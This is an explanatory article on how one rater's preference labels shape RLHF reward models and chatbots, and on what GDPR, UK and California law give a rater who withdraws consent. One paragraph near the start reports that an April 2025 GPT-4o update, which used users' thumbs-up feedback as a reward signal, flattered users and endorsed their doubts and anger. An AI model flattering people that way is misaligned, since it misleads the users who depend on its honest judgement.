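# Withdrawing consent after preference data has trained a reward model

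## How does one rater's feedback shape a reward model and a chatbot?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A company gathers thousands or millions of these labels and uses them to adjust a language model until it tends to write the kind of answer raters chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

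The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets raters withdraw their consent where a company relies on it. Deleting the row that records a rater's choice is easy, but by the time the rater asks, developers have usually used it to fit a reward model (a model that gives any answer a numerical score), trained a chatbot on the scores, and perhaps used that chatbot to train another model. What withdrawal can achieve depends on how a single choice affects all of those models.

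### The rater's screen

Raters may be paid contractors, ordinary chatbot users or volunteers. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives labels in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented example. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, as they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

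Chatbot users become raters when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two answers, often without thinking of it as work. Their clicks can matter a good deal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which probably amplified the problem. Other raters volunteer on Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie.

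A form may ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Some forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while an early one from Anthropic had eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary record of which answer won, so strong and slight preferences are recorded the same way. A single task can also yield many labels. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

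A stored label consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice, plus an identifier for the rater if the vendor or developer has kept one. Someone other than the rater may well have written the prompt. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so one record could contain a customer's prompt and a contractor's choice.

### From labels to a reward model

Raters disagree, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore has to predict how likely people are to choose each answer. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

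P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0, so equal scores mean even chances. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters.

To train the reward model, developers search for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label contributes this loss, and training pushes the average down:

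loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher and small when it scores the chosen one much higher. The strength of a label's push on the gap between the two scores is one minus the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. So a label that the model already predicts with 95% confidence has little effect, while one it gives a low probability has a large effect.

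The reward model is a large language model with a final layer that outputs one number. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so a label on two answers about a tax form can slightly shift the scores of answers about anything else that the network represents in a similar way. No separate part of the model stores the contribution of one label or one rater.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

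Researchers call the language model under training the policy. It begins as a copy of a model that developers have usually already trained on examples of good answers. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Left unchecked, this would drive the policy towards whatever odd text happens to score highest, so developers add a penalty for drifting. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. Training then maximises the average, over prompts and the policy's own answers, of

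r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how much this divergence counts relative to the rewards, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the model it started from.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. That quantity equals the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution:

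π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The trained policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) cancels when two answers are compared, so the policy's odds between them are the starting odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Real training only approximates this, because networks have limits and developers stop early, but the formula shows that the rater's choice affects the policy through the gap.

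A rater's feedback can shape the policy's responses to prompts the rater never saw. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement-learning stage, so the contractors' comparisons influenced the policy at that stage only through the reward model's scores.

### Training on labels directly

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the reward model from the pipeline. If a reward determines a best policy, the equation also runs backwards, and a policy implies a reward:

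r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula makes Z cancel again, since only gaps count. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy itself, label by label:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling new answers. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The change is larger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer.

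When a chatbot is trained through a reward model, a rater's label affects the chatbot only indirectly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, argue that developers cannot directly unlearn a comparison from such a chatbot, because it outputs single answers and the training record is a comparison of two. That obstacle seems less absolute with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss applies comparisons directly to the chatbot. But the rater's choices then shape the chatbot's weights directly, so if the rater withdraws, developers have no reward model to correct first.

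Many developers use both routes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first used reward models to pick out good answers as fine-tuning examples, then ran a small round of DPO, followed by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

### One rater in a hundred comparisons

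Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons of the same two answers, A and B, and 60 favour A. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for A matches A's share of the votes, σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives a reward gap of ln(60/40) = 0.405. The labels balance there because the 60 for A each pull the gap up with force 0.4, and the 40 for B each pull it down with force 0.6.

One rater gave ten of the 100 labels, all for A. Without those labels, the count is 50 to 40 and the reward gap is ln(50/40) = 0.223. The reward model's probability for A drops from 60% to about 56%, which few people would notice.

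Removing one rater's labels can change the policy much more than the reward model. If β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, then training on all the labels makes the policy's odds for A exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. Without the one rater's labels, the odds are exp(0.223/0.1), or about 9 to 1. When the policy gives one of these two answers, the share that are B therefore rises from about one in 59 to about one in ten.

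| β | Odds for A with all 100 labels | Odds for A without the rater | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 1.56 to 1 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 6.2 |

The amplification comes from β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how the same effect bears on minority preferences in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They calculate that with β at 0.1 and an accurate reward model, an answer that more than 70% of people prefer takes over 99% of the policy's probability in a two-way choice. They also caution, and this applies here too, that real reward models tend to overfit their labels, so β partly serves to correct the scale of the scores and the distortion may be minor.

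Assuming equal starting odds is also a simplification. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model very often favoured one answer overwhelmingly, perhaps because longer answers have far lower probabilities. If the starting model favours B by 100 to 1, the rater's ten labels still multiply the odds for A by 6.2, but that raises A's probability only from about 1% to 6%.

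How the rater voted matters as much as how often. If the ten labels had split six to four, like everyone else's, removing them would leave 54 against 36, which is the same ratio, so the gap would not change. Few real pairs get close to 100 labels. A reward model learns mostly from pairs that one or a few people have judged, and it applies what it learns across all of them. The arithmetic therefore shows how an effect can grow between the label and the chatbot, but the size of one rater's effect in a working system has to be measured.

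### Where the label has gone by release

By the time the public can use the chatbot, a single label may have left traces in all of these places:

- Stored records. The vendor and the developer may each hold a copy, and there may be backups. If the developer has published the dataset, strangers hold copies too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources.
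- Reward-model versions. Developers tend to add new labels to the old ones and train again. Meta's team trained each new reward model on every batch to date, so a label from its September 2024 batch went into at least four successive versions by the end of December.
- Policies. The label acts through DPO, through reinforcement learning, and through the reward model's choice of fine-tuning examples. It can also affect which candidate gets released, since Meta's team compared candidates partly by how often the reward model preferred their answers. Each released policy then held the conversations from which the team drew material for later raters to judge.
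- Machine-made labels. The Skywork team used human-checked labels as worked examples in the instructions to language models, which then labeled further pairs. It also used the human labels to find a reward model's weak spots and to choose the best version. The final reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs, most of which no human on the project had checked.
- Derived models, meaning models that developers train from an earlier model or on its outputs. Meta's chatbot started from the company's Llama 3.1 model and reused that model's preference data. Of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, the Skywork team found that 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

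A label can change a model without entering its training set. For image generation, Meta's team had several people review each example and kept only the examples on which they largely agreed. A rater who dissented could cause an example to be excluded, and deleting that rater's label afterwards would not restore the example.

### Influence without information

A rater's influence is the difference between the trained model and the model that would have resulted without that rater's labels. Information about the rater is whatever someone with access to the model could learn from it about that person. Stored records contain a lot of information about the rater, at least while an identifier links them to a name. A trained model may be influenced by the rater's labels without revealing anything about the rater.

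In the example, the reward model retains only a gap of 0.405 from the 100 votes. Any 60-40 split produces the same gap, whoever cast the votes. Nobody could tell from the gap whether a particular rater took part or which answer that rater chose, even though the rater's ten labels multiplied the policy's odds by six.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, used simulated raters to explore what happens when preferences are pooled. When a small reward model learned from about 33,000 comparisons by one rater, its scores reproduced that rater's whole pattern of preferences. A model trained on one person's comparisons is therefore close to a profile of that person. The researchers then mixed the labels of two raters, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked it hot, without recording who had given which. The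 resulting model favoured lukewarm coffee, which matched neither rater's preferences even though both had shaped the model.

Pooling raters' feedback does not guarantee anonymity. In the coffee experiment, the researchers separated the two sets of tastes again with no identifiers in the data, although the same approach failed on a language model. A real reward model also has billions of parameters, enough to memorise particular labels, unlike a single fitted number. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs overfit after a single pass through the data when they shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings into one dataset. Raters who also write text probably leave more personal information in the data. Meta's annotators rewrote poor answers, and a rewritten answer contains a person's own phrasing, while a preference label contains only a choice.

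The distinction matters because a rater and a regulator may have different concerns. The GDPR protects information that relates to an identifiable person, but a rater who no longer wants to have helped build a product is objecting to their influence on it. A company could truthfully tell the rater in the example that its chatbot holds no information about them, and keep running the chatbot even though that rater's ten labels multiplied its odds of giving answer A by six.

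## What rights does a rater have on withdrawing consent?

A rater who withdraws consent has rights over a preference label only if the label is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether a label is personal data may depend on who holds it, because a data vendor usually knows the rater's name, while the AI company may see only a code.

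### Is a preference label personal data?

The EU Court of Justice, which has the final say on what EU law means, decided a similar question in Nowak (C-434/16) in December 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the professional body that ran it for his script. The body refused because it did not consider a script personal data. The Court disagreed, holding that "any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers reflected his knowledge and thinking, examiners used them to judge him, and the result could affect his career.

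The Court also considered the examiner's comments on the script, which are closer to a rater's work. It held that the comments were Nowak's personal data, since they assessed his performance, and that they were also information about the examiner. One record can be the personal data of several people. A rater is in much the same position as the examiner, except that the rater assesses answers written by a language model.

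The Court went further in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The Court held that a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and so necessarily relates to the author. Regulators do not need to examine the opinion's content, purpose or effect to establish that link. The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

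A preference label seems to be an opinion in this sense, though the Court has not ruled on one. A label could still count even if, as a company might argue, a click reveals far less than a written comment, because the Court set no minimum length for an opinion. The company might also argue that paid raters apply the developer's instructions instead of their own tastes, but examiners apply marking schemes too. If a vendor also uses the labels to decide which raters to keep, the labels relate to the rater through their purpose and effect, just as Nowak's answers related to him.

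In Nowak, the Court also held that the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data. By analogy, the rater's data would include the choice, any rating of how strong the preference was, any written reasons and the identifier, but not a prompt or answer that someone else wrote. A company could then delete the choice and give the same two answers to another rater. The Court added that candidates cannot use the right to correct inaccurate data to fix wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what they wrote. A rater presumably could not use that right to reverse an old label either.

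### When the AI company sees only a code

The SRB replaced the commenters' names with random codes before passing their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. It kept the list matching codes to names, which Deloitte could not access. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, argued that such coded data is always personal data because somebody can still link it to a name.

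The Court rejected that view. Pseudonymised data stays personal for the organisation that holds the key, but it may not be personal for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify anyone. This depends on the cost, time and technology that identification would require, and on what help is available from others. In Breyer (C-582/14), a 2016 case about visitors to German government websites, the Court held that a visitor's changing internet address could be personal data for the website's operator, because the operator had legal means to have the visitor identified through the internet provider.

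Suppose a vendor sends an AI company labels from "rater 4417". The labels are personal data for the vendor, which knows who the rater is because it pays them. They are probably personal data for the AI company too if its contract lets it ask for the rater's identity, for example to investigate cheating. The company has a good argument that it holds no personal data if the contract forbids such requests, the vendor doesn't share the key linking codes to names, and the records contain no free text. That argument weakens as the record grows, because thousands of choices under one code, with times of day and written explanations, could help someone work out who the rater is.

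An AI company that decides what raters judge, who may take part and what happens to the results may be a controller (the organisation that must answer for the processing), with the vendor acting on its behalf. In IAB Europe (C-604/22), a 2024 case about online advertising, the Court held that an organisation can be a joint controller without direct access to the data. An AI company can therefore be responsible for how the labels are collected even if it never looks at the raters' names.

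Regulators decide these roles case by case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, proposes the same approach where one company gathers web data for another to train on. The proposal is in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

EDPS v SRB gives raters one firm protection. The Court held that an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on its own position when it collects the data. A vendor that can identify its raters must therefore tell them which AI company, or at least what kind of company, will receive their labels, even if the labels are not personal data in that company's hands.

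### From withdrawal to erasure

A rater might give valid consent in January and withdraw it in June, after the company trains a reward model on the rater's labels in March.

Article 7(3) lets the rater withdraw at any time, without giving a reason. The company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting, and must have told the rater about this right before they consented. Withdrawal is not retroactive, so the March training run remains lawful. In June, the company must stop whatever it was still doing with the labels on the basis of consent. That includes new training runs and also storage, because the GDPR treats keeping data as a form of processing. Whether running the finished model also counts as processing depends on whether the model contains personal data.

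Article 17(1) requires a controller to erase personal data without undue delay in several situations, including when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis for the processing remains. Some records clearly do have another basis. For example, tax law may require the vendor to keep a record of what it paid the rater, even after the rater withdraws consent.

It is harder to say whether a rater can have their labels erased, because the company might respond that it has a legitimate interest in keeping them. The wording of Article 17(1) leaves room for another legal basis, but under the EDPB's Guidelines 05/2020 on consent, a company cannot switch to one after the rater withdraws. It must choose its basis before it collects the data and tell people which one it chose. The EDPB considers it unfair to ask for consent and then rely on a different basis when the person withdraws.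 The guidelines do not bind courts, but a company that told raters it relied on consent would have a weak case for claiming another basis.

A rater is also entitled to erasure if the processing was unlawful from the start. This can put a rater whose consent was invalid in a stronger position than one whose consent was valid. If the January consent was invalid and the company had no other legal basis, the March training run was unlawful, and the company cannot rely on the rule that protects processing done before withdrawal.

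Article 17(3) lets a company keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. In a dispute over pay, for instance, a vendor could keep the labels as evidence, but not as training data. There are also exceptions for freedom of expression and certain public tasks. The exception most likely to come up with preference data covers scientific research and statistics, but it applies only if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. This is difficult to show for one rater among thousands, especially if the developer has told the public that no single rater matters much.

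Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell every recipient to which it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The rater can also ask who those recipients are. If the controller published the data, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. This matters for open preference datasets, which developers copy and merge into larger ones.

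The vendor can send the notice without naming anyone, for example by asking the AI company to delete every record from rater 4417. If the labels are not personal data for the AI company, the vendor probably still has to send the notice under the logic of EDPS v SRB, because the labels were personal data when the vendor shared them. But the AI company would have no duty under the GDPR to act on the notice, and only its contract with the vendor could oblige it to delete the labels.

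When the company relies on legitimate interest or a public task instead of consent, the rater has no consent to withdraw but can object under Article 21. The rater must give reasons that relate to their own situation. A rater who fears that a published dataset will expose their political views has such a reason, while one who has merely come to dislike the company may not. The company must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the rater's interests, or it needs the data for a legal claim. While it checks, the rater can ask it to store the labels without using them, which would keep them out of any training run. A successful objection leads to erasure under Article 17(1).

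Companies have one month to respond to any of these requests, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. Under Article 11, a company does not have to fulfil some of these requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person asking.

### Consent, contract or legitimate interest

The rater's position therefore depends heavily on which legal basis the company chose, often before the rater saw the first pair of answers.

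| | Consent | Contract with the rater | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can the rater stop further use of the labels? | Withdraw at any time | End the contract, after which the company may use only what it still needs for it | Object |
| Does the rater need a reason? | No | No, though the contract may set a notice period | Yes, one from the rater's own situation |
| Can the company refuse? | No, for whatever rests on consent | Yes, while it needs the labels for the contract | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds or needs the labels for a legal claim |
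| When must it erase stored labels? | On withdrawal, if no other basis or exception applies | When it no longer needs them for the contract | When an objection succeeds, or when it no longer needs them |
| Can the rater demand a reusable copy of data they provided? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does lawful training before the request stay lawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The basis in the contract column is of limited use to companies because it covers only processing that is necessary for a contract with the rater personally, and an AI company's contract is often with the vendor. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), decided in 2023, the Court held that "necessary" processing must be objectively indispensable to something the contract promises the person. A vendor needs to record a rater's completed tasks in order to pay for them. It is much less clear that the vendor needs a reward model to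 be trained on those tasks, since the rater would have earned the same money if the developer had thrown the labels away.

Consent from paid raters raises a different problem. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but people who depend on an employer for income can seldom refuse without fearing the consequences. The EDPB therefore concludes in its Guidelines 05/2020 that consent cannot and should not be the basis for most processing of workers' data. It allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences, such as when an employer wants to film part of an office and offers equivalent desks elsewhere to staff who don't want to be filmed.

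Many raters are freelancers, so the employment passage may not apply to them directly. But according to the guidelines, the same imbalance can exist in other relationships. A freelancer who must click "I agree" to see any tasks has little more freedom than an employee. A vendor could probably obtain valid consent for something optional, such as keeping a rater's labels for a later research project, if raters who declined received the same work at the same pay. A chatbot user who can ignore the thumbs-up button and keep using the service can also consent more freely.

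People who rate answers for a living are the least likely to have given consent that they can withdraw. A company that wants to train on their labels will more naturally rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB draft on web scraping restates the three conditions for that basis: the company or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not override it.

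A chatbot developer would probably meet the legitimate interest requirement, and raters at least know that they are supplying judgements, unlike people whose old posts a company scrapes. The necessity requirement is harder to meet, because a company may need a million labels without needing to know which came from the same person. If so, it should remove the identifiers, but it would then struggle to find the labels of a rater who later objects.

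Processing labels that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health or other matters that the GDPR classes as sensitive requires a further justification, such as explicit consent, in addition to legitimate interest. A rater who compares answers about abortion may well reveal a political or religious view.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are now considering changes that would make consent less important for AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to dig.watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the original version recognised AI development as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test, and gave people an unconditional right to object.

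The Council, where member state governments negotiate, first resisted this part of the package and then adopted a version of it. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the new article on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The article was back by 3 September, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. On 21 October the Council agreed its position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

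Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that Article 88bis, the AI provision, would let companies process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Companies already do this, but the legal basis is disputed. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, because legitimate interest requires it. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company that deliberately asked raters for their political opinions could hardly use the exception for sensitive data.

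Max Schrems, who chairs the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls the deal a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the text would create an automatic presumption that an AI company's interest overrides the interests of the people whose data it uses, including people who were never its customers. The Council refers to the existing right to object under Article 21 and a general duty to organise compliance, but noyb dismisses these promised safeguards because both would apply even if the text didn't mention them.

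The Council's ministers defend the package mainly on cost. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) quotes Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, whose government led the talks, as saying that the measures "will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee promises fewer burdens with "high standards for data privacy". CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a Brussels think tank's report on the Commission's proposal, makes a fuller case for the AI provision. It argues that writing legitimate interest into the GDPR would remove an uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe, although other parts of the package could create new uncertainty.

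The two sides disagree most sharply about whether a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of each group of people affected. If Cornelißen is right that this balancing test would still apply, noyb's claim of automatic permission goes too far. But a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would surely make the test easier to pass. noyb also has a good point about the safeguards, since the Commission had offered an unconditional right to object, while the ordinary Article 21 right requires a reason and lets the company refuse.

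Paid raters might gain a right to object that they now lack. Article 21 does not currently let anyone object to processing based on a contract, but on Cornelißen's reading, the Council would apply it to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That reading is hard to reconcile with noyb's view that the reference changes nothing, and the final wording would have to settle the question. Raters could still withdraw consent under Article 7(3) wherever a company relied on it, but companies would have less reason to rely on consent.

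Article 25a, on pseudonymised data, could matter even more for raters who work through a vendor. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data itself. According to White, member states had opposed that since February, with support from the EDPB and the EDPS. The Council kept the definition and put its rule in this separate article instead. As Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. Passing the data to someone who can would again be processing of personal data. Anyone who processes data on another's behalf would stay under the GDPR throughout.

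This is close to what the Court held in EDPS v SRB, so the article would mostly put existing case law into the statute. An AI company that buys coded labels from an independent vendor could rely on the article with more confidence. A company that directs the vendor's work might not be able to use it, because the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes the controller. The outcome of a dispute between a rater and an AI company would then depend on whether the AI company or the vendor decided how and why to collect the labels.

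The Council also wants the EDPB to give an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying someone, according to an April 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue, and that the definition would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. The law firm Lawgent commissioned his paper, which is summarised in the firm's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

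Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of the package's effects, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI provision, so its vote was not a defence of consent. A month earlier, noyb had accused the German government in *KI* (2026) of seeking to limit people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies.

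None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related rules on electronic privacy. In its *Ranking* (2026), noyb scored these by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. The centre-right European People's Party scored worst, and only the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. An advocacy group's scores cannot predict the vote, but they suggest that the AI provision will be contested.

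Paid raters also have an interest in the outcome, because workers use data rights to find out how companies treat them. Uber drivers, for instance, have used GDPR access requests to defend their employment rights. Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

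### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules on withdrawal, erasure, notification and objection when it left the EU, so a British rater has largely the same rights. Nowak remains part of UK law unless a higher court departs from it. EDPS v SRB was decided after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but need not follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a definition of scientific research that expressly covers commercial work. A company developing reward models could use that definition to argue for the research exception to erasure, though it would still have to show that losing one rater's labels would seriously impair the research. The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing test, such as responding to emergencies and preventing crime, but the list does not include AI training.

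*Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) describes section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code as a right to request deletion of personal information that businesses have collected. The rater does not have to withdraw consent or object first, because the law, unlike the GDPR, does not require companies to choose a legal basis. It applies to businesses above certain thresholds, and since 2023 it has fully covered employees and contractors as well as customers. A business that receives a valid request must delete the information, tell its service providers to do the same, and notify third parties to which it sold the information unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

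The exceptions are broad, however. A business may keep information that it needs to perform a contract with the person, or that it uses internally in ways the person would reasonably expect. A vendor or developer could argue that someone paid to compare chatbot answers expects the company to train on the results. That argument is weaker when the vendor has sold the labels to another company, since the expected-use exception covers only internal uses.

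## Does the duty to erase reach a model that has already been trained?

When a rater withdraws consent and the company deletes the stored labels, the reward model and the chatbot don't change. The GDPR obliges the company to change them only if they contain the rater's personal data, however much the rater's labels influenced them. If they do contain it, keeping and running them counts as processing that data, and the rater can ask for erasure under Article 17.

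National regulators had no common position on whether a model can contain personal data, so the Irish regulator requested one in September 2024. The EDPB responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Regulators must take the utmost account of the opinion, but it does not bind courts.

### The EDPB's test

The EDPB considers that a model can never be anonymous if its developers designed it to give out information about people in the training data, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to mimic it. Whether any other model is anonymous depends on what personal data someone could extract from it. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the parameters, as numbers that look nothing like the original record but from which someone may be able to recover it.

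A model of this second kind is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and allow for leaks and unplanned reuse of the model. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough.

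The company has to prove its case. A regulator would look at how distinctive the training records are, how many parameters the model has relative to the amount of data, whether the developer limited overfitting, and how well the model resisted known attacks such as membership inference, which tests statistically whether particular data was used in training. Passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks tried. If the company's documents do not convince the regulator, the regulator can find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

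### What a reward model could reveal about a rater

The opinion does not discuss reward models, but its test can be applied to them. An ordinary reward model has no field for a rater and outputs only a score, so it cannot produce text about one. Someone could still use it to guess a rater's choices. Suppose a vendor deletes rater 4417's choices but keeps a payment record that lists which pairs the rater judged. Anyone with that list and access to the reward model can score both answers in a pair and guess that the rater picked the higher-scoring one.

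Many of those guesses would be right even if the model had never seen the rater's labels, so the relevant measure is how much better it predicts the rater's choices than a model trained without those labels would. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a guess that one of them had chosen the same answer as a colleague would be right about that often. A reward model that guesses right on 75% of a rater's training pairs therefore reveals little about that rater in particular, while one that guesses right on 99% of them contains something close to a copy of the labels.

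Raters who often disagreed with everyone else are the easiest to expose. When a model gives the higher score to an answer that only one person would have liked, it has most likely memorised that person's label. Since the EDPB's test protects each individual, a developer would need to check these raters separately.

The risk also depends on who has access to the names and to the reward model. The vendor knows the names but usually can't use the model. As long as a contract keeps the two apart, nobody can easily make the comparison. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one that only employees can use. Once a developer publishes a reward model's weights, as the Skywork team did, the vendor or anyone who obtains the vendor's records can run the comparison.

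An ordinary reward model that its developer keeps internal and has tested for overfitting would therefore probably pass, at least for raters who only clicked. The result is quite different for a reward model that stores a separate profile for each rater. Developers build these to predict how different people would judge the same answer. A simple version computes the score as

r(x, y, u) = w(u) · φ(x, y)

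Here a shared network produces φ(x, y), a list of numbers describing answer y to prompt x, and w(u) is a list of weights for rater u. The model multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the products. If one entry in φ(x, y) measures brevity, a rater who likes short answers will have a large weight for that entry.

The list w(u) describes one person's tastes and is filed under that person's code. Like the voice model in the EDPB's example, it is meant to reproduce how a particular individual in the training data behaves. It is personal data for any company that can link the code to a name. The company can easily erase it by deleting the row for rater 4417. Deleting the row removes the profile but leaves φ unchanged, and φ retains some of the rater's influence because it was trained on the rater's labels along with everyone else's.

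### What a chatbot could reveal about a rater

A policy produces text, so it can disclose personal data directly. A chatbot trained on the public web can usually state facts about well-known people, and when it can, the GDPR applies to it. But Article 17 gives people a right to erase only data about themselves, so a rater cannot use it to have a politician's date of birth removed from a chatbot.

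A rater who only chose between answers wrote no text for the chatbot to repeat. Any trace of a particular choice is probably fainter in the chatbot than in the reward model, because during reinforcement learning the chatbot learned only from the reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimisation makes a rater's choices easier to infer, because the policy itself implies a reward for each answer. Someone with the weights of both the trained policy and the starting model can compare the implied rewards of two answers and guess which one the rater preferred. Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish both.

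Raters who write or rewrite answers have the strongest claim, because a policy might reproduce a passage they wrote. If the passage includes an anecdote or an unusual turn of phrase, a reader may be able to tell who wrote it, and the rater could point to that output and ask the company to deal with it.

### Hamburg and California

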